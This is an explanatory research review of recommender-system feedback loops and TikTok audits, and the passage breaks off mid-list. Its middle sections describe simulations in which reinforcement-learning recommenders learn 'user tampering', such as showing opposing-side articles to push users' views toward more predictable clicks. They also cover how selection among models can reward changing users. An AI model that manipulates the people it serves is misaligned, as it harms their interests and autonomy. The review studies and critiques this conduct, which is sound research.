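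The researchers compared two training schedules. In the first, users saw random new items for 50 steps, the recommender trained once, and the simulation ran for another 50 steps. In the second, the recommender started after ten steps and retrained at each of the remaining 90. To measure how alike users became, the researchers paired each user with the most similar other user by the recommender's measure, calculated the overlap between their chosen items, and compared it with the overlap under ideal recommendations.

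After a single training, users' choices became slightly too similar, but the effect faded. With repeated training, the similarity kept growing, without a matching gain in how much users enjoyed their items. Users who lost the most enjoyment also tended to make choices most like those of the users they were paired with. The recommender changed only what users chose, since their tastes stayed the same throughout.

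The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining frequency. The group with repeated training also spent 90 steps with recommendations instead of 50, and its recommender began with a fifth as much data from the random period. The difference between training at every step and training once is also far larger than that between retraining every few minutes and retraining daily. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting the data to account for the recommender's influence made users less alike and better off, even with retraining at every step.

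### Tastes that grow with exposure

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models users whose interests change with what they are shown. It distinguishes echo chambers from filter bubbles, which people often confuse. It defines an echo chamber as the strengthening of a user's interest or dislike through repeated exposure, and a filter bubble as the recommender's narrow selection. It calls a user's interests degenerate if they drift without limit from where they started. The authors prove that this happens under mild conditions when the feed shows an item repeatedly, for example if strong interests tend to grow and strong dislikes tend to deepen.

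Their simulation had one user, 100 items and 5,000 steps, with five items shown at each step. A click shifted the user's interest in an item by a small fixed amount, and the absence of a click shifted it by the same amount in the other direction. Jiang and colleagues tested five ways of choosing the items, from fastest to slowest drift:

1. An "optimal oracle" knew how strongly each item would change the user's interest and picked the items with the largest effect.
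2. An ordinary oracle knew her current interests exactly and showed her the five items she liked most.
3. Thompson sampling learned from clicks and explored by drawing its estimates at random from the plausible values.
4. An upper-confidence-bound method also learned from clicks, but favoured uncertain items, as YouTube's system does, and tried every new item first.
5. The last method chose at random.

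All the methods except the random one soon concentrated on about five items. The ordinary oracle is the most relevant to fast updates because it is a myopic recommender that uses the user's current interests without delay or error. It made those interests drift faster than the two methods that had to learn them, which suggests that fresher and more accurate estimates can speed up such a loop. The optimal oracle, which used information about how the user's interests would change, made them drift much faster still. Updating a myopic model does not by itself provide that information.

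Drift was sometimes faster when accuracy was lower. Adding a little random noise to the ordinary oracle sped up the drift, because the noise occasionally brought up an item whose appeal grew quickly. Adding more noise slowed the drift.

A growing stock of items also helped limit drift, which levelled off under random choice and the upper-confidence-bound method and, with faster growth, under Thompson sampling too. Drift continued under both oracles. TikTok gets new videos constantly, but if the items are themes, such as baking or dieting, the stock grows much more slowly.

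Jiang and colleagues chose the rule for how users' interests change, so the simulation cannot be used to test whether real tastes follow that rule. They also did not vary the delay between a click and an update.

Recent work provides better tools for that question but hasn't answered it for retraining intervals of minutes. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) lets researchers adjust the retraining interval. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulates two years of recommendations based on real data, but it retrains the model monthly and varies how often users follow the recommendations. Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, propose a way to measure how well a retrained model keeps old patterns while adapting to new ones.

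### When speed corrects a loop and when it amplifies one

Faster updates correct errors when the feed keeps showing the mispredicted videos and users' behaviour is partly independent of the model. If the baking lesson's prediction starts at 0.8, each retraining halves the error, so retraining more often shrinks it sooner.

Retraining also helps when people change for reasons outside the app. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) model data that come partly from users' response to the model and partly from outside changes. The stable point then moves, and retraining follows it. They show that retraining on the latest data works well if the point moves slowly and badly if it jumps unpredictably. The part of the data that doesn't depend on the model also makes convergence easier, because the model can influence only the rest.

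Faster updates are more likely to amplify a loop when the model's recommendations determine what data it can learn from. In the example with baking and pranks, the chance that baking looks worse is 16% after one clip of each and about 7% after 20 clips of each. A mistake is also easier to reverse after 20 clips because the estimate for baking is no longer zero. A model that updates after a day might collect those 20 clips from a varied feed, since the delay accidentally allows exploration, while one that updates within minutes may narrow the feed first.

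Deliberate exploration can have the same effect without the delay. *PIE* (2023) describes a live test on a video service that separated the effect of showing people unfamiliar videos from the effect of learning from their reactions. Showing the videos alone raised a measure of connections between users and creators by 0.55%. Doing both raised it by 3.5%, while viewing and retention did not change significantly. The feedback loop increased the benefit here because the system had new material to learn from.

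Companies may still explore too little, because any loss of engagement appears before the benefit. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which describes experiments on one of the largest short-video platforms, reports that ordinary A/B tests of exploration often show neutral or negative effects on engagement. The researchers had to design new experiments to measure the long-term gain from a larger stock of good videos. TikTok's "forced recommendations" are a form of exploration, but the company has not published how many it makes.

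Using recent actions as inputs already creates a fast feedback loop, which made Pinterest's feed slightly less varied. A shorter sync interval adds a second loop through the model's parameters, which can carry the pattern into later sessions and to other users who see the same videos.

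## Whether a short-sighted recommender can learn to change its users

In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, a recommender that always showed a user her current favourites made her interests drift, although nothing in its design rewarded the drift. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the stronger claim that recommenders learn to change people because doing so increases their reward. If he is right about feeds like TikTok's, a recommender that learns faster could also manipulate its users faster.

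### Russell's argument

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell considers a social media algorithm that maximises the probability of a click. He says the solution is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to learn what people like and show them that (quoted in *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum). A predictable user is easier to supply with items she will click on, and Russell thinks people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

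Suppose a moderate user clicks on 30% of the political clips she sees, while a committed partisan clicks on 60%. Suppose also that 20 provocative clips would turn the moderate into a partisan, but she would click on only two of them instead of the usual six. The feed would lose four clicks at first, then gain 30 extra clicks for every 100 political clips it showed her. An algorithm can learn this strategy only if a training step credits the 20 provocative clips with the clicks that came later.

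### What the loss rewards

A model trained on the next reaction has no such step, because the user's clicks next month are labels only for next month's clips.

The baking example from the previous section shows exactly what is missing. The model predicted a chance q that the user would like a lesson, and her actual chance was p = 0.2 + 0.5q. The slope of the expected loss, which tells training whether to raise or lower q, has two parts:

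slope = 2(q − p) + 0.5(1 − 2q)

The term 2(q − p) is the effect on the loss of changing the prediction while the user's behaviour stays the same. The term 0.5(1 − 2q) is the effect on the loss of the change in her behaviour that the prediction causes. At q = 0.2, the terms are −0.2 and +0.3, so the full slope is +0.1. Lowering q would therefore reduce the loss by making her easier to predict. Ordinary training treats the logged reactions as fixed, so it raises q because it calculates only the −0.2 and omits the +0.3 that Russell's argument depends on.

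Russell's algorithm maximises clicks, whereas a ranking model is trained to predict users' reactions accurately. The ranking formula then favours clips with high predicted reactions, but it scores each clip only on the reactions predicted for that clip.

His argument applies much better to long-horizon recommenders, such as Kuaishou's system for shortening the time until users return. YouTube also ranks watch-page videos with a reinforcement-learning model, according to *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026), but that model would be myopic if its γ were 0.

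### Objections and replies

The person who opened the forum discussion accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubted that current ones do. They argued that people are hard to change, so the gain from making them more predictable would probably be lost in noise or be tiny compared with the gain from showing them what they already like. They also distinguished preferences from information. A user who discovers a new channel may watch its next ten videos because she now knows it exists, even though her tastes haven't changed.

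One reply was that training will select a model that changes users if doing so lowers the loss, regardless of intention. This is true when the loss counts the later effects, but whether it does so for a myopic model is the point in dispute. A useful test from the discussion is to ask whether training would still produce a model that recommends extreme content if such content did not make people more predictable. One participant guessed that it would, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term. A myopic recommender could then fill a feed with such content, and perhaps change its viewers, even if predictability played no role.

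Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, raised a different objection in a 2019 exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He said that companies train AI systems in advance, and that the systems then carry out their task without regard to the objective, so they can't invent new strategies. Online training weakens this objection because the model keeps learning while it serves users, though what it learns still depends on the loss.

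LeCun added that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent as a criterion about two years before. Russell replied that this proved his point, since Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. His reply is fair as a point about objectives, but it isn't evidence that the system had learned to change anyone. In the same exchange, Russell advised against using reinforcement learning with a fixed objective in systems that deal with people. This narrower warning is easier to defend than the passage in his book.

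### Simulations with a longer horizon

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) traced the causal route that Russell's argument requires: a recommendation changes the user's opinions, and her new opinions affect her later clicks and therefore the recommender's later rewards. They call it "user tampering" when a recommender exploits this route. To test for it, they ask whether the system would have learned to recommend something different if recommendations had no effect on opinions. This is a more precise version of the forum's thought experiment. A myopic recommender gains nothing from changing the user's opinions in this way, because it optimizes only the immediate reward.

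In one simulation, a recommender offered each user 30 articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and 10% for the others. The researchers assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side would make users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance. The recommender learned by Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that estimates the long-run reward of each choice.

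With a left-wing user, the recommender spent most of the first quarter of the session inferring her politics. In the second quarter it mainly showed her right-wing articles. She rarely clicked on them, but they pushed her further left. It then switched to left-wing articles for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed centrists, whose views it could not change, what they liked.

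A much simpler policy earned similar rewards. It recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stayed with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming because training repeatedly produced tampering when a nearly harmless policy would have done about as well. The result also gives the critics some support, because the extra reward from tampering was small even in an environment built to permit it.

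In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared short-sighted and long-horizon recommenders in the same simulation. They represented tastes as directions on a circle, with all users starting near 130°. Users' tastes shifted towards what they expected the feed to offer. Around 80° and 270°, users chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from anyone it moved there.

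The researchers scored the items users chose in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

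The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but judged by their original tastes, users would have got nothing out of what they chose. The myopic recommender shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less. Adding the penalty kept tastes much closer to where they began. It also reduced engagement by almost 30%, which left the penalised system below the myopic one, though Carroll and colleagues describe the reduction as slight. A company that judges its feed by engagement would have little reason to adopt the penalty.

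They also proposed predicting such shifts before deployment, using a model trained on users' past choices to estimate how users' tastes would develop under a new recommender. In the simulation, the model correctly ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but it overestimated the total of the unpenalised system's three scores as 8.91 instead of 6.33.

Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would do better by changing its users. Their results show that such a system can learn to do so, but not how often real feeds offer that opportunity.

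### A field experiment with sleep reminders

On a real platform, it is hard to tell whether users have changed or the recommender has learned more about them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers to go to sleep. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform raised these clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. It removed the boost for each user after they had received one clip.

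The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign, and engagement stayed higher for weeks afterwards. These effects are surprisingly large given that only 18.5% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

Luo and colleagues attribute the increase to the recommender, which they say had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities. It therefore rarely showed them celebrity videos and got little data that could correct the mistake. In their account, the boosted clips supplied that data, and the feed then offered more celebrity entertainment. If so, the recommender detected an existing taste, which seems more likely than a single clip creating a new one. But weeks of extra celebrity videos may also have strengthened that taste, and higher usage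 is consistent with either explanation.

The experiment suggests that a shortage of informative reactions can limit a recommender more than slow updates do. The platform was already updating its model continuously, but the model apparently still needed a deliberate boost to learn what these users liked.

Political attitudes may be harder to change. In research that manipulated more than 130,000 recommendations, even heavy-handed adjustments had limited effects on people's policy views, though the exposure was short.

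### How selection can bring the incentive back

When a company chooses between models it has trained, the choice can reward effects that the training loss omits. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with learners designed to be short-sighted. The paper defines "auto-induced distributional shift" as a change that an algorithm causes in its own data. It calls an incentive to cause such a change "hidden" if the learner would not act on it even with unlimited training.

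They built two small environments, which they call unit tests, to check whether an incentive stays hidden. In one, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its previous choice.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Cooperating resembles showing a clip that gets fewer clicks today but makes the user more profitable tomorrow, so the designers want to avoid it here. A learner with γ at 0 should defect, and the ordinary myopic learners almost always did.

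The other unit test is a prediction task with two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. A guess above 0.5 for one of them adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error, but it removes the randomness from the other number in the next step. Ordinary training passed this test too.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, population-based training. It trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and slightly varies settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still trains only on its immediate reward, but one that happened to cooperate earlier now has a higher reward, so the outer loop is more likely to copy it. With large populations and frequent selection, the learners often cooperated, and they also failed the prediction test.

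The second cause was a correlation that can mislead a myopic learner even without an outer loop. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards even though it lowers the current one. Q-learning with γ = 0 mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, although only from a specially chosen starting point. The learner could not see its previous choice, so a ranking model that receives the user's recent history as input should be less prone to this mistake.

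The researchers also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Each recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict which article a user would choose. The outer loop compared 20 recommenders every ten steps and copied the most accurate.

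Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users shifted faster. Often only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps. At the same accuracy, recommenders trained with selection changed users more than those trained without it when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. The result held only if the mix of users could change faster than their interests, and some drift occurred without selection because it was built into the simulation.

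Their proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner changes a user in a way that would raise its later rewards, a competing learner gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours learners that do this. This worked well in the unit tests, apart from some cases with small populations and very short intervals. In the news simulation it did not noticeably reduce the drift. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies diverge, so what works for one set of users fails for another.

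### Faster learning and faster selection

The short intervals in these experiments separated rounds of selection between learners, not parameter syncs, so the results don't imply that sending new parameters every minute would bring out a hidden incentive. Shortening the sync interval speeds up learning but doesn't change the objective. If that objective is the user's next reaction, then however often the model is updated, each update leaves out the effect on the user's later behaviour.

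The strongest argument for a danger relies on the misleading correlation in the Q-learning runs. If a feed has shown someone pranks for weeks and she now enjoys them, the model may attribute her enthusiasm to today's prank when the earlier ones created it. This assumes that the model has too little of her history to separate the two effects. Even then, faster updates would mostly make it learn the mistaken pattern sooner. Fast learning can still speed up drift in users' interests as a side effect, as in the simulations by Jiang and colleagues, even without an incentive to change anyone.

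Selection among model versions is a more plausible source of pressure to change users. Suppose two ranking models predict reactions equally well, but one produces a feed that leads one user in 100 to open the app on one more day a month. If users average 20 active days a month, that raises active days by 0.05%, about the size of a typical improvement at ByteDance. The company would launch that model without needing to know why it did better. Tuning value weights by their effect on return visits can reward the same change.

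A model can do equally well in an A/B test by changing its users or by simply finding better videos. Douyin's gain from RankMixer was still growing after eight months, which could mean that users were forming habits or gradually noticing a better feed. ByteDance has not published a test that separates these explanations.

Testing more candidates makes selection stronger. If the true effects of candidate models on active days follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05%, the best of 10 will raise active days by about 0.08% on average, and the best of 100 by about 0.13%. If changes in users account for a tenth of the variation between candidates, they will account for about a tenth of the winner's gain in both cases. These figures assume perfect measurement, so the real gains would be smaller.

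Ordinary A/B tests miss some of these effects. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) points out that a new model usually serves a small group while the old one still shapes content popularity, creators' incentives and the data for future models. A test can therefore detect new habits among that group's users, but not what would happen if creators everywhere adapted to the new feed.

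Companies have begun to automate this kind of selection. At YouTube, agents based on large language models propose changes to the ranking model, screen them quickly on stored data and test the best in live experiments judged by business metrics. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* reports that, measured across YouTube as a whole, the agents' improvements were on average larger than those from 64% of the launches engineers had made by hand over six months. *RecHarness* (2026) lists several similar systems but warns that letting agents explore freely leads to many costly, noisy trials with low success rates.

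Users won't form habits any faster just because agents produce candidates faster. If a company shortens its live tests from two months to two weeks to keep up, a model that slowly changes people will have less time to show an advantage. The pressure toward such models would be strongest if the company ran many long tests at once. A short sync interval could add to this pressure indirectly, because a model that has changed a user's tastes could exploit the new tastes sooner and so look better before the test ends.

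Regularly reshuffling users between test groups would work like context swapping, since a model would no longer keep the users it had changed. It would also make it much harder to measure retention, which is one of the things these companies most want to know.

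## Audits with automated test accounts

Outside researchers can create TikTok accounts and record what the For You feed shows each one, though they can't run A/B tests on the platform. These test accounts, also called bots or sock puppets, follow a script, so the researchers know what each one watched and skipped. Real users' viewing histories reflect natural behavior better, but researchers can't control what those users watch.

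### From a script to a percentage

The researchers give each account an age, a location and an interest. They don't disclose the interest to TikTok and store it only in the script that runs the account, often as a list of hashtags. When a video matches the interest, the script lingers on it or replays it. Otherwise, it swipes to the next video. Software records every video in the feed, people or programs classify the videos by theme, and the researchers calculate each theme's share of the feed over time.

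The way a test account classifies videos can distort an audit's results. A script that reads only hashtags will skip a tearful video tagged "fyp", which signals to the recommender that the account is not interested. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) instead uses a language model to label each video's topic and stance. Under the model's instructions, a video that mocks ridiculous claims about vaccine side effects counts as support for vaccination, a stance that hashtags alone would rarely reveal.

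Recording a feed is also difficult because TikTok's videos start automatically, so viewing the feed can change it. For *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), researchers trained 25 accounts by having them watch left-leaning or right-leaning videos. They then requested recommendations from TikTok's servers, read the first ten video IDs in each reply and closed the session before any video played. They excluded accounts whose feeds still didn't show the intended leaning after retraining. This is reasonable for a study of comment sections, but the remaining accounts can't be used to measure how reliably TikTok detects a leaning.

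### The account that watched sad videos

The Wall Street Journal's 2021 investigation used more than 100 automated accounts that signaled their interests only by pausing on or rewatching videos with related hashtags or images, according to 5Rights Foundation's *TikTok's Secretive Algorithm Unpacked by The Wall Street Journal*. 9to5Mac reported that the feeds began with very popular videos that moderators had vetted, then moved to less popular ones that matched each account's interests. TikTok fully learned many accounts' interests in less than two hours, and some in under 40 minutes.

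The Journal described one account, kentucky_96, in detail. Its script gave it an interest in sadness and depression.

| Videos shown | Minutes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Under 3 | The account watched a 35-second sad video twice |
| 38 | About 7 | The feed showed a breakup video tagged "sad" |
| 57–60 | – | The account watched videos about heartbreak and emotional pain |
| About 80 | 15 | The feed showed more videos about relationships, but the account lingered on mental health instead |
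| 224 | 36 | Videos about depression and mental health now outnumbered those about relationships |

After the test account's first 36 minutes of watching, 93% of the videos in its feed were about sadness or depression. The account had spent less than ten seconds on the average video, so TikTok already had 224 reactions to learn from.

The Journal concluded that TikTok can work out a user's interests solely from how long she lingers on videos. The experiment supports this, but it can't show that lingering counts for more than a like or a follow, because the accounts gave no other signal.

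### Accounts registered as minors

In September 2021 the Journal reported on what TikTok showed 31 accounts registered as users aged 13 to 15, according to Christianity Daily's *Social Media App TikTok Exposed Minors To Videos Featuring Inappropriate Content*. The Christian Post's *TikTok served videos with adult content to minors* reported that one account registered as a 13-year-old received at least 569 videos about drug use, addiction and online drug sales.

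That December the Journal published a test of a dozen accounts registered as 13-year-olds. The accounts first watched videos about alcohol, gambling and weight loss, then abruptly switched to weight loss alone. The feed responded immediately, according to Psychiatry Redefined. The Daily Universe reported that the accounts were shown more than 32,000 weight-loss videos between October and early December, which is about 2,700 per account. Senators Baldwin and Klobuchar (2022) cited the test in a letter asking how TikTok would carry out its plan to avoid recommending series of similar videos.

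In late 2023 the Journal ran eight accounts registered as 13-year-olds that lingered on videos about the war in Israel and Gaza. Its article, republished by To Vima, defines a rabbit hole as the point where more than half the videos, averaged over the previous 25 and the next 25, are about the war. Five accounts reached that point within 100 videos of the first one about the conflict, and two more within the first 250. An account in restricted mode, which is meant to limit unsuitable content, soon had a feed almost entirely about the war. The war dominated the news at the time, so some of these videos would probably have appeared in any new user's feed.

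### The single-minded bot

TikTok replied in 2021 that the bots' behaviour was not representative of real users. In 2023 a spokeswoman made the same criticism of the war experiment, saying that real teenagers also search, comment, follow other users and watch many kinds of video.

The way ranking works supports this objection. Suppose a bot plays every 20-second sad clip twice and leaves everything else after 2 seconds. An accurate model will predict 40 seconds of watching for the next sad clip and 2 for a baking lesson. If the ranking formula rewards watch time and nothing limits repetition, the feed will fill with sad clips, and the bot will keep watching when a person might get bored and close the app. A bot that rewatched only baking lessons would get a feed full of baking.

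A depressed teenager may linger on sad videos almost as consistently as a bot. Even a bot that behaves unrealistically can test whether TikTok's limits on repetition work. In 2021, those limits did not stop the feed of kentucky_96, a Wall Street Journal bot, from becoming 93% sad videos. The Journal also found that the feeds of bots with diverse interests soon became much narrower, as 9to5Mac noted. Amnesty International later tested accounts with mixed interests and got a different result.

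### Amnesty International's tests

Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023) describes 40 accounts registered as 13-year-olds, half in the United States and half in Kenya. TikTok disabled nine of the Kenyan accounts, leaving 31 to analyse. Each ran for just under an hour a day for ten days and rewatched videos whose descriptions contained terms from a list. The accounts did not like, comment, search or follow.

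| Terms that triggered rewatching | Mental-health videos in US feeds |
|---|---|
| 150 mental-health terms | Peaked at 40–55% between days 5 and 8 |
| The same 150, then only 64 darker terms from halfway | Similar peak, then a decline after day 5 |
| The 150 mental-health terms and 480 general ones | Under 1% |
| 480 general terms | 2–4% in three of five accounts |

The accounts with mixed interests did not fall into a rabbit hole, which supports TikTok's objection. But their list contained about three times as many general terms as mental-health ones, and general videos are probably much more common on TikTok, so these accounts may rarely have rewatched a sad video. The test doesn't show what happens to someone who divides her attention evenly between sad and general videos.

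In the second group, fewer than 1% of the videos shown to most accounts matched the darker terms, so the accounts had little to rewatch after the switch. Their feeds then became less focused on mental health, which suggests that a narrowed feed can widen again when an account stops lingering on videos about the topic.

The researchers also classified 540 videos by hand, with three reviewers for each. The share they judged potentially harmful rose from 17% on the first day to 44% on the tenth. Almost half of the videos in this broad category described personal experience of anxiety, depression or self-harm without romanticising it. About 4% of all the videos glamorised or trivialised such problems, or described or encouraged self-harm or suicide.

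The feed narrowed faster when a researcher scrolled by hand. On an account registered in the Philippines, 58% of videos from the twelfth minute on were about anxiety, depression, self-harm or suicide. One likely reason is that a person can recognise a sad video from its music or captions, while the bots relied on its description.

For Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), a researcher first scrolled by hand on three French accounts registered as 13-year-olds. Within 20 minutes the feeds were almost entirely about mental health, and within three hours all three accounts had received videos expressing suicidal thoughts.

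The automated part used a better method, called cloning. Researchers exported the viewing history of one of these accounts and had new accounts play the same videos for the same lengths. They waited 30 minutes for TikTok to update, then collected at least 201 recommendations from each account without sending any watches or skips. Ten accounts copied different portions of the history, with two accounts per portion, and two more served as a baseline.

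When sad videos that the account had rewatched made up 4.9% of its history, almost 13% of the new recommendations were sad. When they made up 7.6%, 16% were sad. Amnesty International concluded that TikTok multiplies sad content, but these figures compare numbers of videos rather than time spent watching. Suppose an account sees 100 clips of 20 seconds each. It plays 5 sad clips and 15 others about mental health twice, and skips the other 80 after 2 seconds. Sad clips are 5% of the videos but 21% of the viewing time. A recommender that showed sad clips in proportion to viewing time would show more of them than Amnesty's accounts received.

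When a cloned history contained self-harm videos, TikTok also recommended more of them, but they made up a smaller share of the recommendations than of the history. Amnesty acknowledges that 12 accounts is a small sample. TikTok did not comment on the findings before publication.

### Which signals personalise a feed

Academic researchers have tried to compare lingering on a video with other signals. Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, ran pairs of accounts on TikTok's website in the summer of 2021. In most tests, one account liked videos, followed creators or watched some videos for longer, while the other only scrolled. If their feeds differed by more than those of two identical accounts, the researchers attributed the extra difference to the action.

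Identical accounts that took no action had only about a third of their videos in common. Without a control pair, auditors could therefore mistake TikTok's ordinary variation for personalisation.

Boeker and Urman found that following a creator had the strongest effect. Likes and watch time had similar effects, though the paper's abstract ranks likes higher and its results section puts watch time slightly ahead. They said they could not confirm the Journal's findings, but their results do not contradict its evidence that lingering alone is enough to narrow a feed. They also pointed out that a user can undo a like or a follow but cannot "unwatch" a video.

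Three and a half years later, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to reproduce this study and two others. The work took about nine person-months, partly because the earlier studies' code was incomplete or unavailable. In the new tests, watch time had the strongest effect. Playing a video twice had only slightly more effect than playing it once, but playing it four times had a strong effect. The earlier studies had found little added effect from watching more than 75% of a video.

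These differences don't prove that TikTok changed its algorithm. When Mosnar and colleagues requested the accounts' data from TikTok, the viewing histories were almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. Follows made on the website were missing even for accounts that were not bots. Likes and follows made there may never have reached the recommender, which would make watch time look more influential by comparison.

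The results also depended on how similarity was measured. Pairs of videos in the feeds of two identical accounts shared 10% of their hashtags on average. Mosnar and colleagues compared this with the 35% similarity in the older study and inferred that TikTok's recommendations had become more diverse. But the older figure counted identical videos, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. In the location test, accounts in different countries looked very different when the researchers calculated the proportion of shared hashtags, but the gap was much smaller when they counted two videos as similar if they shared at least one hashtag.

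Mosnar and colleagues conclude that the findings of one-off audits often hold only briefly. The videos on TikTok change constantly, and without records of what earlier accounts saw, researchers can't tell a change in content from a change in the algorithm.

### What audits reveal about update speed

The tests by the Journal and Amnesty measure how many videos or minutes a feed takes to narrow, but new inputs to the model could explain the narrowing on their own. Each sad clip that kentucky_96 rewatched changed the account's viewing history, whether or not ByteDance sent new parameters to the serving model during those 36 minutes.

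The weight-loss test has the same problem, because TikTok already had a record of that interest when the accounts switched to it entirely.

Amnesty's 2023 test suggests that other factors can matter more than update speed. Among US accounts with the same list of 150 terms, some first reached a peak in mental-health videos after 500 to 600 videos, while others took 1,500 to 2,000. TikTok presumably updated its model on the same schedule for all of them, so the difference more likely came from which videos each account happened to see early on.

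Boeker and Urman noticed that the difference between paired feeds dropped sharply around weekends. They presumed that TikTok software releases caused the drops, and adjusted their data to remove them. But weekends could also change what people post and watch, and the experiment could not separate these explanations.

A better test would keep the accounts' behaviour fixed while time passed. Cloning makes this possible, and *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) already uses it in TikTok's mobile app to compare feed controls on accounts with the same initial history. A test of update speed could work like this:

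1. Every hour for several days, a new batch of accounts plays the same 100 videos, including some sad ones, for the same lengths of time.
2. After 30 minutes, researchers collect 200 recommendations from each account without sending back any reactions.
3. Another batch does the same with a neutral history, to show changes that affect everyone, such as a news event or the time of day.
4. The researchers compare the share of sad videos from hour to hour, counting only videos more than a month old so that new uploads don't affect the result.

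The cloned accounts always supply the same history, so a change that the neutral accounts don't share would suggest new parameters. If TikTok used Monolith's schedule, the daily copy of dense parameters might cause a jump at the same hour each night, while the frequent embedding updates might cause gradual drift. Other explanations would be possible, such as a change in the value weights or in the popularity of older sad videos.

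Researchers could also vary the wait, collecting recommendations from some clones immediately and from others after five minutes or two hours. If the feed had already adapted fully in the immediate collection, new parameters would be an unlikely cause, since even Monolith takes minutes to send them. If the share of sad videos kept rising after the accounts stopped watching, either new parameters or inputs that TikTok calculates with a delay could be the cause.

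The test would need about 5,500 recommendations per batch to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 16% to 18% in the share of sad videos, at the usual 5% significance level. That means 28 accounts an hour, or 672 a day, plus the neutral accounts. The actual number would be higher, because recommendations to the same account are not independent.

TikTok's defences against bots make an experiment of this size difficult. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts near the end of their audit and 15 more afterwards. Another team had planned to record political recommendations until January 2025 but had to stop in November 2024, when TikTok stepped up its bot detection. TikTok could run a much simpler test by delaying new parameters for a random control group of real users, as Tencent did.

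## Audits with users' donated viewing histories

Real users' viewing histories avoid TikTok's objection to test accounts because they record what people watched and skipped. Researchers obtain them through data donation, in which users request their history from TikTok and share it with them, usually for a small payment.

### What a history contains

The file gives a link to each video and the time it started, so researchers have to infer watch time from the gaps between start times. If one video starts at 12:12:12 and the next at 12:12:24, the user probably watched the first for 12 seconds. A long gap may mean the user put down the phone. Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, treated gaps of more than 105 seconds as breaks. Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Behavioral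 Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, used a cutoff of 181 seconds.

TikTok's export also omits taps on "Not Interested", as iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025) points out. Researchers can't tell from a link and a time whether a video came from the For You feed or a search, or which version of the model chose it. Above all, the history leaves out the videos that TikTok considered but didn't show. If half of someone's feed is about football, researchers can't tell whether cooking videos ranked just too low to be shown or were never considered.

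Donors also select themselves, and users with the most troubling feeds may be the least willing to donate them. Yang and colleagues invited 1,590 survey participants to donate and obtained 107 usable histories. Zannettou and colleagues aimed their Facebook advertisements at Americans, but 52% of their 347 donors lived in Africa, where the researchers suspect the payment was more attractive. *Digital Data Donation With Adolescents* reported a much higher donation rate for TikTok, 65.8%, though many of the young people worried about sharing sensitive information.

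### How much of the feed reflects past behaviour

Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, analysed the first 1,000 videos in the histories of 220 of Zannettou's donors. They wanted to separate videos that exploit a user's known interests from those that explore new ones. They labelled a video "exploit" if it met at least one of these conditions:

- It had the same creator as one of the previous 50 videos.
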